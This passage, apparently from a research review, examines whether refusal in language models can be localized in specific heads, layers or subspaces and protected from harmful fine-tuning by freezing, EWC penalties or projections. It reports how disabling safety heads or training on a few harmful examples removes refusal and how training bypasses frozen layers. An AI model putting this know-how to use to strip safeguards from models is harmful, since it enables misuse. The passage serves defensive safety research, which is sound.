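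The other obstacle is the amount of computation needed to test every combination of weights. A million weights form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs and 1.7 × 10¹⁷ triples, and 7 billion weights form about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ pairs. Studies of interactions in language models therefore work with larger parts, such as attention heads and layers.

### Self-repair

Language models compensate for missing parts. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues disabled one attention layer at a time while a model recalled facts, and another layer often made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the effect in models of several sizes and families, though the repair was usually incomplete.

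The best-documented case of interaction is a circuit in GPT-2 small. In a sentence where Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, three attention heads help the model name Mary as the recipient. Gong and colleagues measured how strongly the model preferred the right name to the wrong one. Deleting the three heads lowered this preference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Deleting all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, which is a large positive interaction.

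Gong and colleagues find such backups by comparing each head's deletion effect before and after removing a known set of heads. The difference is the sum of the head's interactions with that set, of every order, and computing it takes only two runs per head plus two shared runs. They scored the resulting ranking on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every backup ranked above every other head. It scored 0.94, while the best ranking computed on the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were removed.

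The evidence from other mechanisms is much weaker. The ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven of twelve further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a first set of parameters to remove, and single deletions can't identify that set in the toy backup circuit.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backup components switch on when a signal's source is deleted. They argue that later components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that deleting the source merely removes this opposition. Suppose one component adds 3 to the preference for an answer and a later component cancels a third of that, leaving 2. Deleting the first lowers the preference by 2, deleting the second raises it by 1, and deleting both lowers it by 2. The interaction is 2 − 2 + 1 = +1, the same as for backup, even though nothing has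 replaced the source.

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. One or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. As the researchers weakened the signal from those neurons in steps, 68 of 81 later components responded roughly linearly, whereas a dormant backup would do nothing until the signal fell low enough and then switch on. Of those 68 components, 52 were counterweights. These proportions may not hold elsewhere, because the components all promote or suppress words about truth and the task involved a single answer token.

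Both accounts may be partly right. In the GPT-2 circuit, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to two heads that normally suppress the answer, and found that the backup heads worked differently. The distinction matters for safety because a backup keeps the behavior going after its main source is removed, while a counterweight only makes that source look less important. A researcher can tell them apart by deleting only the suspected component, which strengthens the behavior if the component is a counterweight and changes nothing if it is a dormant backup.

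### Safety heads under different kinds of deletion

None of those studies measured refusal. The closest evidence comes from work on attention heads. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in Llama-2-7B-chat in two ways. One makes a head attend equally to all earlier tokens, so it can no longer pick out the important ones. The other shrinks the head's output almost to zero. The two methods' lists of the ten highest-ranked heads barely overlapped.

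The table gives the rise in attack success on a set of malicious instructions, in percentage points, for one to five disabled heads.

| Method | Heads ranked for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal attention | The whole dataset | 63 | 68 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| Output shrunk | The whole dataset | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Equal attention | Each request separately | 66 | 28 | 33 | 48 | 56 |
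| Output shrunk | Each request separately | 7 | 20 | 32 | 24 | 28 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the request. But a head made to attend equally to every token still sends output to later layers, and that output is now a poor representation of the request. The large effects may come from this distorted output disrupting later layers rather than from the loss of information needed for refusal. Shrinking the head's output has almost no effect, which fits this explanation, but other components could also be compensating for the head.

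The third row shows that adding single scores can badly mispredict the joint effect. Disabling the top head for each request raised attack success by 66 points, but disabling the top two raised it by only 28. The interaction is −38 points or lower, unless disabling the second head alone reduces attack success. Some of this interaction may be an artifact, because Zhou and colleagues found that removing too many heads produced nonsense, which they counted as a failed attack.

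Later studies disagree about how concentrated refusal is. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) ranked heads by how far their outputs point in a direction associated with refusal, and found that disabling a few of them bypasses safety. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) deleted the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time, and refusal never dropped. In a 14-billion-parameter model, removing a whole attention layer reduced refusal only for the first of 40 layers, from 100 to 69 percent on 16 requests. These results would make sense if the remaining heads compensate for the removed ones, but also if refusal depends mainly on the MLPs, which the study didn't test.

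Real models also contain rough counterparts of the chain and the bypass. In *From Detection to Refusal*, heads that detect harm act on refusal heads through neurons in between. Deleting those neurons weakened the refusal heads' contribution more than deleting the detection heads did. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal. Disabling a small share of heads, chosen for this effect, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent.

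### Does safety have its own subspace?

Interactions would be less of a problem if everything safety depends on sat in a separate part of the model. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a part among directions, which are patterns of change across many weights at once. A subspace is all the combinations of a chosen set of directions.

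The researchers used five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of the safety-trained version and found the directions in which the difference was largest. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on 20,000 math problems, 4,000 harmful answers, or a mixture of the two, and kept only the part of each update that lay in those directions. As a control, they did the same with random directions. They repeated the experiment with models trained only on safe answers, in case ordinary post-training had obscured the result.

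Harmful updates were no more concentrated in the top directions than useful ones, and neither was more concentrated there than in random directions. The top directions did have more influence on behavior. The following results are for fine-tuning on data that was 20 percent harmful. GPT-4o-mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and math accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Measure | Before | Random half of directions kept | Top half kept | Whole update |
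|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Math | 47 | 52 | 55 | 60 |
| | Harm | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | Math | 61 | 64 | 65 | 73 |
| | Harm | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 | 1.99 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Math | 74 | 75 | 75 | 81 |
| | Harm | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.96 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect general learning rather than safety. Their table supports this less clearly than their summary suggests. Keeping the top half of the directions instead of a random half added 0.12 to harmfulness in all three models, but added 3, 1 and 0 points to math accuracy. These differences are small and have no error bars, so they are at most weak evidence that the top directions matter more for harm than for math.

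Two other tests support their conclusion. In the first, removing the top directions from the mixed update reduced math accuracy faster than removing random ones, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting those directions gave no advantage. In the second, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates and found that useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed safety training. In the models trained only on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the useful update and the safety update.

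This is fairly good evidence against a clean safety subspace of the kind they looked for. It doesn't rule out a sparse set of safety weights, because a few scattered weights needn't line up with the largest directions of change. Math was also the only useful task they tested. They found that activations on harmful and harmless prompts occupy overlapping subspaces too, but two groups of points can lie in the same plane and still be easy to separate, so this result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of prompt diverge in the middle layers.

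### Weights that refusal shares with understanding

The third premise of the argument for protection is that safety weights can be separated from those needed for general ability. This can fail when refusal and general ability share a weight. Suppose weight u helps the model understand requests and weight v turns that understanding into a refusal, so that refusal is R = uv, while general ability depends on u alone. Both weights score highly for refusal, but u also scores highly on ordinary instructions. Subtracting the utility region therefore removes u and leaves only v as the safety region, even though refusal depends on both.

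Freezing v then protects only one of the two parameters that refusal depends on. If fine-tuning lowers u from 1 to 0.5, refusal falls by half even though v hasn't changed. Freezing u as well would prevent this, but fine-tuning could then no longer adjust u for the new task. The risk is greatest when the new task uses u differently from ordinary conversation, since fine-tuning tends to leave u unchanged when the task needs its current value.

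Zhou and colleagues put the base model's attention weights into Llama-2-7B-chat, and the hybrid stayed nearly as safe as the original. The safety heads' contribution must therefore come largely from pretraining, which suggests that these heads also serve more general purposes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that some heads contribute both to refusals of harmful requests and to refusals for lack of knowledge, and that the pattern varies between models.

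However, disabling the safety heads in Llama-2-7B-chat only slightly reduced its performance on five standard question sets, so the model apparently doesn't need them for those tasks. Multiple-choice questions don't test everything a head might do, though. The heavy overlap between safety and utility regions in SafeNeuron's results is more direct evidence that parameters important for safety may also matter for utility.

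### A factorial experiment with 32 runs

Billions of weights have too many interactions to measure, but we can measure every interaction among five groups of weights, such as the early, middle and late MLPs and the early and late attention modules. Changing each group or leaving it as it is gives 2⁵ = 32 versions of the model to evaluate. Deleting a whole group would break the model, so the change should be milder, such as replacing the group's weights with their fine-tuned values. This is a coarse version of the coin-flip design with 64 modules, which needed 66,000 evaluations.

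The 32 refusal rates determine 5 single effects, 10 pair interactions, 10 triple interactions, 5 interactions of four groups and 1 interaction of all five. The formula for pairs extends to triples, where the interaction is the effect of changing all three groups, minus the effects of changing each pair, plus the effects of changing each group alone.

A researcher can calculate the interaction between two parameter groups from four runs that leave the other three groups intact, or average it over all eight settings of those three groups. With 400 requests per run, a refusal rate near 50 percent and independent errors, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the first method and 1.8 for the second. The standard error for the five-way interaction is about 14 points, so only a very large interaction would be detectable.

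A strongly positive interaction between two parameters would point to a backup or a counterweight, and a strongly negative one to a chain. However, an interaction can also be negative because the refusal rate can't fall below zero. If each of two changes alone lowers refusal from 100 to 20 percent, the separate drops total 160 points but the joint drop can't exceed 100, so the interaction is at most −60 points whatever the mechanism. Using weaker changes or a measure without a floor, such as the log-odds of refusal, avoids this problem.

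The experiment also needs a control for the size of the changes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used such a control in a vision network. It compared the effect of removing blocks with the effect of same-sized disturbances unrelated to what the blocks computed, and found that compensation depended on the content of the blocks. An equivalent control for refusal would repeat the runs with random weight changes that match the real ones in size at each layer.

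Grouping hides some interactions. If both routes of a backup lie in the middle MLPs, that group just looks important. If a backup and a chain link the same two groups, their interactions can cancel to zero. The same can happen with a backup for drug requests and a chain for cybercrime requests if the refusal rate is averaged over both. Reporting results separately for each kind of harm requires no extra runs. Splitting groups does, and each additional group doubles the number, so ten groups need 1,024 runs and twenty need about a million.

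## Whether freezing high-scoring weights preserves safety

The last premise of the argument for protection is that freezing the right weights preserves the behavior. In the toy circuits, whether this is true depends on the weights that stay free. Suppose a defender freezes weight a at its trained value of 1, and further training can move the other weight anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Circuit | Refusal with a frozen | Lowest refusal that training can reach |
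|---|---|---|
| Backup, R = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 | 1 |
| Chain, R = ab | b | 0 |
| Bypass, R = a(1 − c) | 1 − c | 0 |

In the backup circuit, freezing weight a protects refusal completely, even though every gradient-based score for a is 0. In the chain and bypass circuits, a has the highest possible SNIP score, but freezing it does not guarantee any protection.

A defender could protect chain or bypass by freezing both weights. In a real model, the defender would have to find every weight that could end refusal if changed, including weights like c that do nothing in the trained model.

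The training data determine whether the unfrozen weights change. Training on harmful examples directly reduces refusal, while training on ordinary instruction data affects it only as a side effect. Most of the evidence for freezing comes from ordinary data.

### Results with ordinary training data

Shen Li and colleagues made an influential case for freezing whole layers in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). Their SafeLayer method freezes the middle layers, which they consider crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and trains the rest. The exact layer boundaries later failed to replicate. The training data were ordinary instructions or backdoor data, which teach a model to misbehave when a trigger appears. According to Lee and colleagues, SafeLayer largely preserved refusal, while full fine-tuning destroyed it. The design resembles chain with a frozen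 and b free, but with little pressure on b.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze no weights during the new task. They looked for rows and columns of weights that matter for every harmful request (safety neurons) and for those that matter for ordinary Wikipedia text (foundation neurons). They used examples of refusal to train only the safety neurons that were not also foundation neurons, then trained the model on math problems in the usual way. The table shows the resulting attack success rates, in percent.

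| Training | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 |
| Math only | 41 | 79 |
| Refusals in all safety neurons, then math | 38 | 72 |
| Refusals in the separate safety neurons, then math | 26 | 41 |

Math accuracy was almost the same with and without the separation. Extra refusal training alone, the control in the third row, achieved little. Keeping safety neurons apart from foundation neurons therefore seems to help, at least by the keyword search that Zhao and colleagues used to count harmful answers. It partly addresses the problem that refusal and understanding share weights, because it moves some of refusal into weights that a new task is less likely to change. Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to a shortage of safety neurons that don't overlap with foundation neurons. The method does not prevent harmful training from changing the separated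 neurons.

Qi and colleagues report the strongest results in favor of freezing, using their ESI score. They trained three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on news classification, medical questions or math for about 1,000 steps. They froze all but the 10 percent of weights with the lowest ESI scores. The table shows the rise in attack success, in percentage points, across the nine combinations of model and task. WildJailbreak is a set of harmful requests disguised in convoluted ways.

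| Weights trained | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 8.8–11.4 | 15.3–17.8 |
| Safety neurons separate from foundation neurons | 7.7–9.9 | 13.6–15.6 |
| Lowest 10% by ESI | 0.1–1.1 | 1.7–2.0 |

Qi and colleagues report that safety declined by no more than 1 percent, which slightly understates the decline, but the effect is large and appears in all nine combinations. All the methods trained the same number of weights, so the choice of weights must account for the difference. The low-scoring weights also learned the new tasks, slightly better than random weights did in every case. The middle row provides little evidence about Zhao and colleagues' method, because Qi and colleagues trained the separate neurons on the new task.

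But this experiment froze 90 percent of each model, far more than the 1 to 5 percent in a sparse safety region. In the toy circuits, this would be like freezing a, b and c together and training other weights that hardly affect refusal. The result supports using a score to find weights that are safe to train, but it does not show whether freezing only the top few percent would have worked. Qi and colleagues also did not test training on harmful data.

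### An early failure, also with ordinary data

Wei and colleagues had already tried freezing high-scoring weights in 2024. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, while freezing various shares of the weights that ranked highest for safety. These are the attack success rates afterwards, in percent:

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
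|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 9.6% | 52 | 92 | 94 |
| 28.8% | 38 | 91 | 94 |
| 48.1% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67.3% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing 9.6 percent of the weights, about three times the size of the sparse safety region, made no difference to safety. Freezing two-thirds helped noticeably with 10 training examples but hardly at all with 100. The experiment did not include a comparison with freezing random weights, so even that benefit may come from training only a third of the model, which could do less damage than training all of it, rather than from the score's selection of weights.

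Freezing could have failed because new pathways bypassed the frozen weights, as Wei and colleagues suspect, or because a second link in the chain was left free to change. Either way, the experiment is evidence against the backup case. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* also cites the experiment as evidence that freezing safety-critical neurons does not generally prevent such attacks.

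It is unclear why 100 ordinary examples did so much more damage in Wei and colleagues' experiment than 4,000 did in Qi and colleagues' random control. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter. Wei and colleagues left at least a third of the weights free instead of a tenth, tested an older model, and searched for refusal phrases instead of using Qi and colleagues' stricter judge. Until someone runs both designs with the same judge, we can't tell from these results how many weights must be frozen to preserve safety during ordinary fine-tuning.

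### Harmful training on six models

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues tested whether freezing layers protects a model from deliberately harmful training. They chose the layers with a causal test instead of an importance score. After harmful training had removed a model's refusals, they replaced its internal state at one layer with the original model's state on the same text, for every token of the prompt and the answer. If refusal returned, the layers above could still produce a refusal when given the original state. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth, so they froze every layer up to about that depth in a fresh copy of the model and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples.

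The control experiment froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network. The table shows the outcomes in percent, with ranges over three training seeds. "Unsafe" is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 rated unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal before training | Refusal, located layers frozen | Refusal, control layers frozen | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, control layers frozen |
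|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96 | 0–1 | 0 | 94–98 | 89–92 | 96–97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–3 | 1–4 | 89–94 | 53–74 | 89–92 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100 | 0–2 | 6–7 | 84–94 | 49–72 | 84–88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 89–95 | 23–63 | 89–96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99 | 0 | 2–7 | 92–98 | 65–84 | 77–89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 87–96 | 70–86 | 92–97 |

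Freezing the high-scoring weights did not preserve refusal in any of the models. In the controls, training ended refusal when only the upper layers could change, and also when only the lower layers could. If the two ends of the network were backups for each other, freezing either one would have preserved refusal. The results fit a chain or a bypass, in which changing either part alone can end refusal.

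The failure doesn't seem to depend on the training method or on how Lee and colleagues chose the layers. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B gave the same result as LoRA. Lee and colleagues also froze the SafeLayer layers that Shen Li and colleagues had reported for four models. Refusal rates still fell from at least 93 percent to between 0 and 19 percent, and freezing the published layers protected refusal no better than freezing an equally wide set elsewhere. The original results therefore don't extend to openly harmful data, though this doesn't contradict them, because they came from different training data.

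Very broad freezes preserved safety better in some models. When only the last layer could change, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90 to 96 percent of requests and gave no unsafe answers, and OLMo-2-7B refused 66 to 73 percent. The other four models refused at most 13 percent. The training data contained only harmful examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn a useful task by changing only its last layer.

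### What the second judge found

In all six models, Llama Guard rated a smaller share of answers unsafe when the located layers were frozen than when nothing was frozen. The control freeze had almost no such effect except in Qwen. The improvement from freezing the located layers was small in Llama-3.1-8B and largest in OLMo-2-13B, where unsafe answers fell from at least 89 percent to between 23 and 63 percent.

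The difference between the judges comes from answers that contain no refusal phrase but that Llama Guard rated safe. Their share rose from 7 percent without freezing to 30 percent with it, or 535 of 1,800 answers. Two-thirds of the 535 included a legal or ethical warning, and only one was incoherent. For example, when asked for a program that steals company data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that this was highly illegal and unethical. The phrase matcher counts that answer as a lost refusal, even though it gives the user no help.

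Liu and colleagues saw a similar change when they deleted their 50 refusal neurons, so the phrase matcher may exaggerate the failure here too. But the rates of unsafe answers measured with the classifier are still far too high for a working defense. On Llama-3.1-8B, about nine in ten answers were unsafe with more than half of the layers frozen.

### Where the damage went

Lee and colleagues then repeated the state-replacement test on Llama-3.1-8B models that they had trained with different numbers of frozen layers. The layers are numbered from 0 to 31.

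| Layers frozen | Depth at which refusal returned, by seed |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29 or deeper |
| 0–27 | 30 or deeper |

In one model, freezing the first six layers made no difference because training could still cause damage at the same depth as before. When the freeze was extended to cover that depth, the damage occurred about twelve layers higher. In the other five models, it occurred two to nine layers above the frozen layers.

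The move from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28 shows that the first test correctly located the original damage but did not identify where freezing weights would preserve refusal. With nothing frozen, training also changed the upper layers, but those changes alone didn't prevent refusal when the state at layer 15 was healthy. When training could change only the upper layers, its changes there did prevent refusal. As Lee and colleagues froze more layers, the total change in the weights shrank to 0.55 times its unrestricted size, while the average change in each matrix that was still free grew to 1.57 times its unrestricted size.

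Chain behaves much like this. If training can move both weights, it can lower refusal to 0.25 by halving each. With a frozen, b alone has to fall to 0.25, so it moves one and a half times as far as it would if both weights could move. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports a similar way around a different defense, a strict limit on how far the weights could move. Harmful training restored harmful behavior even under that limit.

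Other measurements suggest that the models could still recognize harmful requests. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original models' internal states to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. After the harmful training, with no weights frozen, the same classifier still ranked the prompts well above chance in all six models. This is consistent with the training disrupting the step from recognition to refusal while leaving recognition intact. The evidence is weak, though, because a newly trained classifier could separate the prompts almost as well in three base models that had never had safety training.

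### Locating a fact and editing it

In 2023, Hase and colleagues found a similar gap between locating facts in a model and changing them. They located facts with causal tracing, which works much like the state-replacement test. For the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, adding noise to the building's name lowers the model's probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original internal states a few layers at a time and checks which layers bring the answer back.

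Researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and tried to overwrite each fact by editing one MLP layer. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest possible rise. The average was 99 percent when they edited layer 6 and above 96 percent for every other layer they tried except the last. Yet tracing placed many of the facts well outside the early and middle layers that editing methods usually change.

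Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit. Edits at layer 6 did not work better for the facts that tracing located there. The correlation between tracing results and edit success at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and it was near zero at most other layers. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent.

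These last figures probably overstate how badly tracing did. When nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has little variation to predict, and much of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues found a relationship in one variant of the task, designed to match the tracing procedure closely, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

The high editing success rates matter more to a defender than the correlations, because if an editor can overwrite a fact at almost any layer, freezing the layer where tracing locates it will not protect it. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B had the same weakness.

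### A few harmful examples

Freezing the weights worked much better against small amounts of harmful data. Lee and colleagues compared runs in which a few harmful examples ended most of an unprotected model's refusals. The figures are refusal rates after training, in percent.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Control layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5 | 91–96 | 16–24 |
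| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18 | 95–98 | 30–50 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5 | 21–52 | 1–5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2 | 33–60 | 26–35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13 | 85–93 | 80–87 |

On Llama and OLMo-2-7B, the freeze kept refusal close to its original level, and the control shows that it mattered which layers were frozen. So the location test finds the layers through which a small amount of harmful training most weakens refusal. Tulu and Qwen kept only some of their refusals. On Yi, both freezes preserved refusals, which suggests that the training was too weak to distinguish them. OLMo-2-13B isn't in the table because 5 or 10 examples didn't end its refusals even without a freeze.

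On Llama, the protection held at 10 harmful examples but had collapsed by 25. The chain circuit produces a similar change, so no special mechanism is required. Suppose training lowers R = ab by moving each free weight in proportion to its gradient. After an amount of training t, refusal is e^(−2t) if both weights are free. If a is frozen, refusal is 1 − t, down to a minimum of 0.

| Amount of training t | Refusal, both weights free | Refusal, a frozen |
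|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 |

Freezing weight a halves the initial rate of damage because only weight b is moving. The advantage later disappears, since b keeps falling at full speed while a stays at 1. Bypass gives the same numbers. A short experiment on either circuit would show a benefit from freezing, but a longer one would show that freezing only delays the damage.

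A company that fine-tunes a model for customers is more likely to receive a mixture of useful and harmful examples than a purely harmful set. Lee and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest from a legitimate task. These are the refusal rates afterwards, in percent:

| Harmful share | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Control layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
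| 5% | 0–10 | 74–92 | 2–6 |
| 15% | 0–2 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| 35% | 0–2 | 0–4 | 0–2 |

At 5 percent, Llama Guard's results were consistent with the phrase matcher's. It rated 8 to 16 percent of the frozen model's answers unsafe, compared with 78 to 94 percent without the freeze. The frozen model also learned most of what the unrestricted model did. Its average loss on the legitimate task fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 for the unrestricted model.

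Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing high-scoring weights protects a customer whose training data accidentally includes a few percent harmful examples, but doesn't stop someone who deliberately chooses how many to include. Most of the evidence fits this conclusion. Freezing can work when training affects refusal only slightly or as a side effect, as in the experiments by Shen Li and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues. It fails when someone trains on enough harmful examples, because training can then undo the safety behavior by changing the unfrozen weights.

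The protection against accidents also has limits. In a set of 100 examples, 5 percent is five examples, so the experiment can't show whether the percentage or the number matters. If the number matters, a dataset of 10,000 examples could defeat the freeze with well under 1 percent harmful data. The useful examples might also dilute the harm, which only a test with a larger mixture could show. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, freezing a large share of the weights failed to protect against 50 examples that nobody had chosen to be harmful.

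The most informative missing test would train only the weights with the lowest ESI scores, as Qi and colleagues did, but on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The control would train a random selection of the same number of weights. If the model still refused harmful requests after training on 100 examples, a broad freeze based on an importance score could resist some deliberate attacks on a provider's fine-tuning service. It still couldn't protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads the weights can unfreeze them.

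## Whether penalties and projections preserve safety

Freezing fixes some weights and leaves the rest free. Softer methods let every weight move, but either penalize movement or remove part of each training step. Both can limit changes to a weight like c in bypass, which does nothing in the trained model but has a large gradient. But they depend on knowing how sensitive safety is to each weight, and that sensitivity can change during training.

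### A price on moving important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) trains on the new task with an added penalty:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the weight's value in the safety-trained model, Fᵢ is its Fisher score on safety data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Apart from λ, the sum is the diagonal Fisher estimate of how far the model's answers on the safety data have moved. Wang and colleagues explain EWC in Bayesian terms. It treats the old task as evidence about where the weights should be and approximates that evidence with a bell curve centered on θ*, and the Fisher matrix sets the curve's width.

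Under EWC, if the new task applies a constant gradient gᵢ to a weight, the weight settles after moving |gᵢ|/(λFᵢ). Under the same gradient, a weight with twice the Fisher score moves half as far. EWC never fixes a weight in place, so a large enough gradient, for instance from harmful examples, can still move it a long way.

EWC usually computes the Fisher scores F once, at θ*, and keeps using them as training changes the weights. For firm refusals, these scores can become badly outdated. If training lowers the probability of a refusal from 0.99 to 0.5, the Fisher scores of the weights behind it become about 25 times as high, but EWC still uses the original scores to penalize changes to those weights.

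In LoRA, matrix B usually starts at zero, so changing matrix A has no effect at first and every entry of A has a Fisher score of 0. After one training step, B is no longer zero and changing A affects the model's output. A penalty that uses Fisher scores computed on the adapter's own weights at the start would never restrain A.

### Removing part of each step

A projection method chooses a set of sensitive directions and removes the part of each update that lies along them. If those directions are the orthonormal columns of V, the gradient g becomes g − VVᵀg. A direction can combine many weights, so projection can use the cross-terms that EWC's diagonal approximation omits. Computing V only once, from the trained model, assumes that the sensitive directions stay the same throughout training.

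*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) combines this idea with freezing. It splits the weights into components by their relevance to safety, freezes the relevant ones and builds its trainable adapters from the rest.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, use a projection computed once from the inputs that reach a matrix while the model refuses harmful prompts. They allow only weight changes ΔW for which ΔW times those inputs is close to zero. If the inputs stay fixed, the matrix's outputs for them barely change however far the weights move, because the outputs are linear in the weights. But the inputs can change if training alters earlier layers, so Peng and colleagues also penalize changes in internal features linked to refusal. They report the lowest harmfulness scores among the methods they compared on four models, including when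 a large share of the data was harmful.

Peng and colleagues also argue more generally that limits on weights can't be enough, because activations may drift even when the weights barely change. Their derivation treats changes in weights and changes in activations as independent. For a fixed prompt, though, activations can change only if some weights change. If every trainable matrix kept exactly the same outputs on that prompt, no later layer would receive a different input. Their argument is better read as a warning about approximate projections, matrices left out of the projection, and prompts outside the scoring data.

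A-GEM, an older method from continual learning (training on several tasks in sequence), doesn't assume that importance stays constant, because it computes a new safety gradient at every step. If the update for the new task would raise the loss on stored safety examples, A-GEM removes the part of the update that would raise it. This protects only one direction at each step, that of the current safety gradient.

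### EWC against other methods

In December 2025, Alssum and colleagues published a direct comparison of EWC with other continual-learning methods for preserving safety. They first trained base models on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts with suitable answers. They then fine-tuned the models with LoRA for three passes over 5,000 math problems, 5,000 movie-review sentences or 10,000 coding tasks. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the models' answers to harmful requests from three benchmarks.

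These are the attack success rates for Llama-2-7B after training on ordinary data, in percent. The last column gives the share of coding problems solved after the coding task.

| Method | Safety examples used during the new task | Math | Sentiment | Code | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | No | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
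| LwF | No | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | No | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

EWC helped, but the model still answered 45 percent of harmful requests after math training, and the penalty reduced its coding ability by more than half. The penalty seems to have been too weak for math and too strong for coding. Better tuning might have improved both results, since van de Ven found that the best strength can vary by orders of magnitude depending on how the Fisher score is computed.

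The bottom three methods had an advantage because they used 250 or 500 safety examples during the new task. DER, for example, replays harmful prompts and keeps the model's raw output scores close to stored ones. LwF is a fairer comparison for EWC because it uses no safety examples at this stage. It keeps the model's final hidden states on the user's own data close to those of the safety-trained model. LwF did much better than EWC on math and code, which suggests that limiting changes to the model's outputs works better than limiting changes to its weights.

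Alssum and colleagues then made 10 percent of the training data harmful, but they left EWC out of this test. A-GEM's attack success rates rose to between 6.8 and 16.6 percent, while DER's stayed below 6 percent. LwF's three rates were the same to one decimal place with and without harmful data, so one set may be a copying error. On math with 20 percent harmful data, LwF's attack success rate rose to 55.6 percent. DER's was 4.8 percent even with 30 percent harmful data. However, with 10 percent harmful data, DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests.

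EWC performed similarly in a second comparison. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models on medicine, law and code in turn, with five seeds. Their safety score averages refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 88.7 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 39.2 |
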